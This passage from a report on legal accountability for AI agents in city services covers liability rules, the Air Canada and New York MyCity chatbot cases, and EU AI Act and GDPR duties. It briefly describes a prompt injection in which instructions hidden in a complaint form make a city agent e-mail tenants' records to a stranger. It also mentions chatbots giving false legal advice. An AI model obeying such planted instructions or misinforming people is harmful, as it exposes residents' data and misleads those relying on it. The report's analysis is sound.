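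| Who might answer | The claim | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | She gave a vague instruction and an out-of-date document | Nobody showed her the plate before the renewal went through |
| The assistant's developer | The assistant misread her papers | The city's page showed her the plate, and she approved it |
| The city's vendor | The renewal tool didn't check who owned the car | The city never asked for that check |
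| The city | It issued a permit for a car she no longer owned | It relied on what it received, as it would with a paper form |

A good log would show whether Ana saw the plate, which would weaken either the claim against her or the one against the developer. It can't show how careful the developer should have been.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The developer therefore could not argue there that the assistant alone caused the loss by choosing a plate nobody had told it to choose. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*.

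Ana would still have to prove her case. In an example from a California Legislature analysis, a pedestrian sues over an AI navigation system that "decided" to accelerate, and wins only by showing flaws in its design or testing. The developer can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault. Business groups had feared the bill would exclude such evidence, but the final text expressly allows it.

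The law probably changes little for now, since the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had used the defence successfully. The law may matter more later, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) expects cases where nobody wanted what an AI did and nobody can trace it to a design choice. The wording also covers anyone who "used" AI, which could include Ana. If her assistant falsely reported a neighbour for a building violation and the neighbour sued her, she couldn't blame the assistant's autonomy either.

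### When the city's own chatbot is wrong

Ana would have a better claim against the city if its own chatbot had told her the permit would cover any car she owned. The best-known ruling on this kind of mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot answered that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its answer linked to the actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused the discount.

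The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal reasoned that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

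Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal said this argument implied that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". Some accounts, including the one in the California Senate analysis, attribute that claim to the airline itself.

The ruling is weaker support for a claim against a city than it looks. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The duty of care came from a commercial relationship, which a resident and a city may not have. Governments can also have protections that airlines lack. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that wrong advice from a federal employee couldn't entitle a man to a benefit that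 the statute denied him.

New York's MyCity chatbot gave wrong legal advice for much longer. The city launched it in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the chatbot told them they could take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. Before the errors became public, the city's small business commissioner had mentioned the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government."

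The city kept the chatbot online and added a warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. The warning would make it harder for a business owner to argue, as Moffatt did, that relying on the answer was reasonable. It also shifted the work of checking answers to the people the service was supposed to help.

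Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It did so because a new administration was looking for savings, 22 months after the first reports of illegal advice. A business owner who received a wrong answer in 2024 needed a correction much sooner.

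### A refusal that nobody decided

Now suppose the city's own permit agent reads Ana's lease, mistakes her landlord's address for hers, and rejects her application because that address is outside the zone.

The developer of Ana's assistant has little to answer for, because the assistant sent the right document. The vendor that built the permit agent may owe the city something under their contract, but it has no contract with Ana. The city could blame the vendor or complain that the lease was hard to read, but it is still responsible for the refusal, because Ana applied to the city. She mostly needs someone to read the lease again. She may have no right to money, because in many places a resident can get a wrong refusal overturned but can't claim compensation for it.

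It's also unclear whether the agent was entitled to decide. An official who holds a power by law generally can't delegate it unless the law allows it. Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act permits a fully automated decision only where a legal provision allows it and the office has no discretion. Applying a rule that every permit holder must live in the zone could qualify, but deciding whether to grant a hardship exemption couldn't.

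Requiring a human decision can also hurt the resident. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum by a certain date. He paid, and the tax office later demanded the interest. A majority of the Federal Court held that there was no decision to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. A city could try the same argument if its agent granted Ana a permit by mistake. It should therefore commit in its rules to honor what its agents issue until a person changes it.

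US federal agencies must have human oversight, an impact assessment and continuous monitoring where an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant legal, material or safety effects. These requirements come from an April 2025 memorandum by the White House budget office, which *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) summarises. The memorandum applies to federal agencies, so a city would have to adopt similar requirements itself.

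Dave and colleagues also propose dividing the work of licensing nuclear reactors between agents and people. The applicant's agent and the regulator's agent would exchange questions and documents, while people would make the final safety determinations. Based on past licensing documents and a pilot, they estimate that this would cut costs by 50% to 77%, but that figure is not a measured saving. The same division would suit Ana's mismatched papers, since the city's agent could collect them and a permit officer could sign any refusal.

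In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a permit arguably has such an effect. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to state their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

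A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a clerk signs it. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it when refusing a loan. A city clerk who approves everything the permit agent proposes may therefore not count as human involvement. The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, but the omnibus law of July 2026, described below, amended only the AI Act and two other regulations and didn't make that change (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

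### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU AI Act assigns most of the duties for a high-risk system to its provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. For the permit agent, the provider would normally be the vendor and the deployer the city.

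| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, tests and documents the system, and shows that it meets the requirements | If it is a public body, assesses the effect on people's fundamental rights |
| During use | Monitors performance and corrects or withdraws a faulty system | Follows the instructions, assigns competent staff to oversee the system, and tells people that it helps decide about them |
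| After a serious incident | Reports it to the authorities | Informs the provider and then the authorities |

The AI Act covers any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A city can also become a provider, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or adapting a general assistant to decide who gets housing aid.

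Under the Act, high-risk uses in public services include deciding who qualifies for essential benefits, reducing, withdrawing or reclaiming those benefits, sorting emergency calls, and dispatching ambulances or fire crews. For most kinds of listed system, the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on the system for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Ana's parking permit probably isn't on the list, so these duties may not apply to her case.

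The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply to anyone yet. The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before those rules were due to start, according to the National Law Review. It postponed them to December 2027 for systems such as benefits assessment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The Act's transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, so companies already have to design chatbots to let people know they are dealing with a machine.

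The delay also affects systems already in use. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, says that a hiring system marketed before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely unless someone substantially altered it. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A city that buys a benefits system in early 2027 could therefore use it for about three and a half years before the high-risk duties apply, unless its contract imposes them sooner.

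### A complaint that makes the city's agent leak data

In the housing complaint case, someone hid instructions in a public form, and the city's agent e-mailed other tenants' records to that person. Suppose one of those records was Ana's. She delegated nothing and made no mistake. The person who wrote the complaint is most obviously at fault, but the city may never identify them.

The vendor would find it harder to deny responsibility for a stranger's attack now that prompt injection is widely known. Developers publish the rates at which such attacks succeed, so a vendor can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen one. The model's developer can cite the same figures to show that it never promised a model that resists every attack. The city, or a vendor acting for it, decided to let one agent read the form, open other tenants' cases and write to strangers.

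In the EU, Ana would first seek compensation from the city, which is the controller under the GDPR and answers for unlawful handling of personal data. A vendor that handles data for the city is liable only if it broke its own duties or ignored the city's instructions. If both are at fault, Ana can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share.

A leak doesn't automatically make the city liable. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on claims against Bulgaria's tax agency after hackers had published data on millions of people. It held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency has to prove its measures were appropriate. It also held that fear of misuse can count as damage. A city whose agent could open only the case it was handling would find it much easier to prove that its security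 was appropriate.

Payment also can't restore Ana's privacy. Accountability here means telling her quickly what leaked, so she can protect herself, and removing the agent's access to other tenants' cases.

### A thousand agents that each did nothing wrong

Suppose the registry's calendar can handle 500 requests a second. One morning, 1,000 assistants each send one request a second, within the limit for each caller. The calendar goes down for three hours, and Ana misses the deadline for a certificate she needs for a new job.

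Although the log can identify every caller, she can't sensibly sue another resident. A court usually asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, and if any one assistant had not called, the other 999 would still have overloaded the calendar. No assistant broke a rule either.

The developer is easier to hold responsible than any individual resident if most of the assistants came from one company, because that company could have spread out their requests. If they came from 20 companies, that argument fails too. The vendor is at fault only if it promised the city more capacity. The city is most responsible for the outage, because it limited requests from each caller but not the total. But a city that has to run a service competently doesn't usually have to compensate everyone who couldn't use it for a morning. It could still be accountable without paying, by explaining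 the outage, limiting total requests, and accepting late applications from everyone affected.

### Who should pay

Making the user responsible is consistent with the traditional law of agency, which generally binds people to what their human agents do within the authority they were given. Ana chose the assistant, benefits from it, and knows best which car she drives. If she bore none of the cost, she would have less reason to read the approval page. But she can't inspect the model or negotiate the developer's terms, and the approval tests described earlier suggest that people often approve harmful actions even when asked to confirm them.

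A developer can prevent far more errors than Ana can. If an assistant confuses old and new registration documents, correcting it once protects every user, while warning Ana protects only her. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued more generally in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. But that isn't always the developer. The city could have compared the plate with the vehicle register, and some residents will run free software with no company behind it.

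New EU rules move partly in this direction. Member states must apply a revised product liability law to products marketed after 9 December 2026. The law covers software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The law applies to injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so it wouldn't cover Ana's parking fines.

The argument for making the public body pay is that it opened the interface, wrote its rules and controls the records, and residents can always find it, whereas a start-up may fail and disappear. Paying for errors would also give the city a reason to build better checks. But taxpayers would then cover private companies' mistakes, and a cautious city might offer no write tools at all. The California Senate analysis warns that even the narrow rule on autonomy could increase local agencies' exposure to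 lawsuits and their insurance costs.

A shared fund or insurance scheme would avoid arguments about fault that cost more than the loss. If agents made 100,000 renewals a year and 0.5% of them caused losses averaging $100, a contribution of 50 cents per renewal would cover the $50,000 total. A fund might also be the only realistic source of money after something like the calendar outage.

The arithmetic assumes a steady flow of errors. If 10,000 assistants all made the same mistake, as in the earlier example, the losses would be $1 million, or 20 years of contributions. A fund also reduces the incentive to be careful, because developers pay the same whatever their record. Charging a higher rate to developers whose assistants make more errors would help, but the scheme would then need the evidence about fault that it was meant to avoid.

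None of these positions works for all four cases, mainly because each combines two questions: who should correct the record and who should pay for the loss. It seems better to separate them. The city should correct the record no matter who caused the error, because nobody else can. Whoever controlled the step that failed should then pay for the loss, so the assistant's developer would pay for the misreading of Ana's papers, and the city and its vendor would pay for the leak. A small fund could pay where no such step exists or where finding it would cost more than the claim.

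### What accountability requires in practice

People can't challenge an action they don't know about. A refusal letter should state that an AI agent took part, which facts it relied on and how to object. Everyone the action affected must get this notice, including a neighbour whom someone's assistant reported. Cities can also publish which AI tools they use. Lebanon, New Hampshire, posts a full list, and San Jose reviews each year how its algorithms affect residents, according to WSFL. Such a list helps journalists and researchers, but Ana also needs to know that an agent read her lease.

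The city then needs a way to reverse the action. For the wrong vehicle, staff would:

1. pause the assistant's access if other residents might have the same problem;
2. put the right plate on the permit, effective from the original renewal date;
3. cancel the fines issued since that date;
4. send the correction to every system that copied the wrong plate, including any parking contractor's;
5. tell Ana what they changed and search for similar errors.

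Reversal is much easier if the city has planned for it. If the permit database can't backdate a correction, Ana would have to contest each fine separately.

An appeal should go to a person who can see the original documents and has the authority to overturn the result. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary of Ana's lease will probably repeat the agent's mistake. The time limit for appeals should start when she receives the notice, and she should be able to appeal by phone or at the counter. Staff should also check a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, because the people with the least time and confidence may never complain.

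A city also needs an office that takes complaints about the system as a whole. A 2025 New York law requires an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the tools that city agencies use and set up a process for complaints and corrective action. The office was due by June 2026, and the budget includes $1.4 million for six employees. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that there was still no sign of the office in July.

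Incident reports need a deadline. After the Medicare portal incident, OpenAI took about four weeks to notify the Australian government of something its staff had already documented. The GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours after it becomes aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay. Under the AI Act, providers will generally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident with a high-risk system, and two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. A suspected leak from the complaint agent would fall under the 72-hour rule. The vendor may discover it first, so the city has to make sure the vendor reports it promptly.

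The contract between the city and its vendor is the place to settle this.

| Contract term | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The vendor reports a suspected leak within 24 hours | The city learns of it weeks later, and so do the residents |
| The vendor gives notice before changing the model or its instructions | An agent that passed the city's tests starts refusing valid leases |
| The city can get the logs and the model's version | Staff can't explain a refusal to the resident |
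| The city can switch the agent off at once | Wrong refusals continue while lawyers exchange letters |
| The vendor helps reverse mistakes and repays losses it caused | The city pays for the vendor's errors |
| The city keeps its data when the contract ends | It can't afford to leave a bad vendor |

These terms do little if nobody enforces them. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found poor project management and poor contract oversight in MyCity, the wider programme that included the chatbot. The city had spent $100 million on the programme.

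The city has no such contract with the developer of Ana's assistant. It could require developers to register before using write tools, and require each registered developer to name a contact, report incidents and help correct errors. A developer that ignored those conditions would lose access. That would give the city some leverage over a company that wants its users' errands to succeed, but none over an operator who never registers and uses the public website instead.
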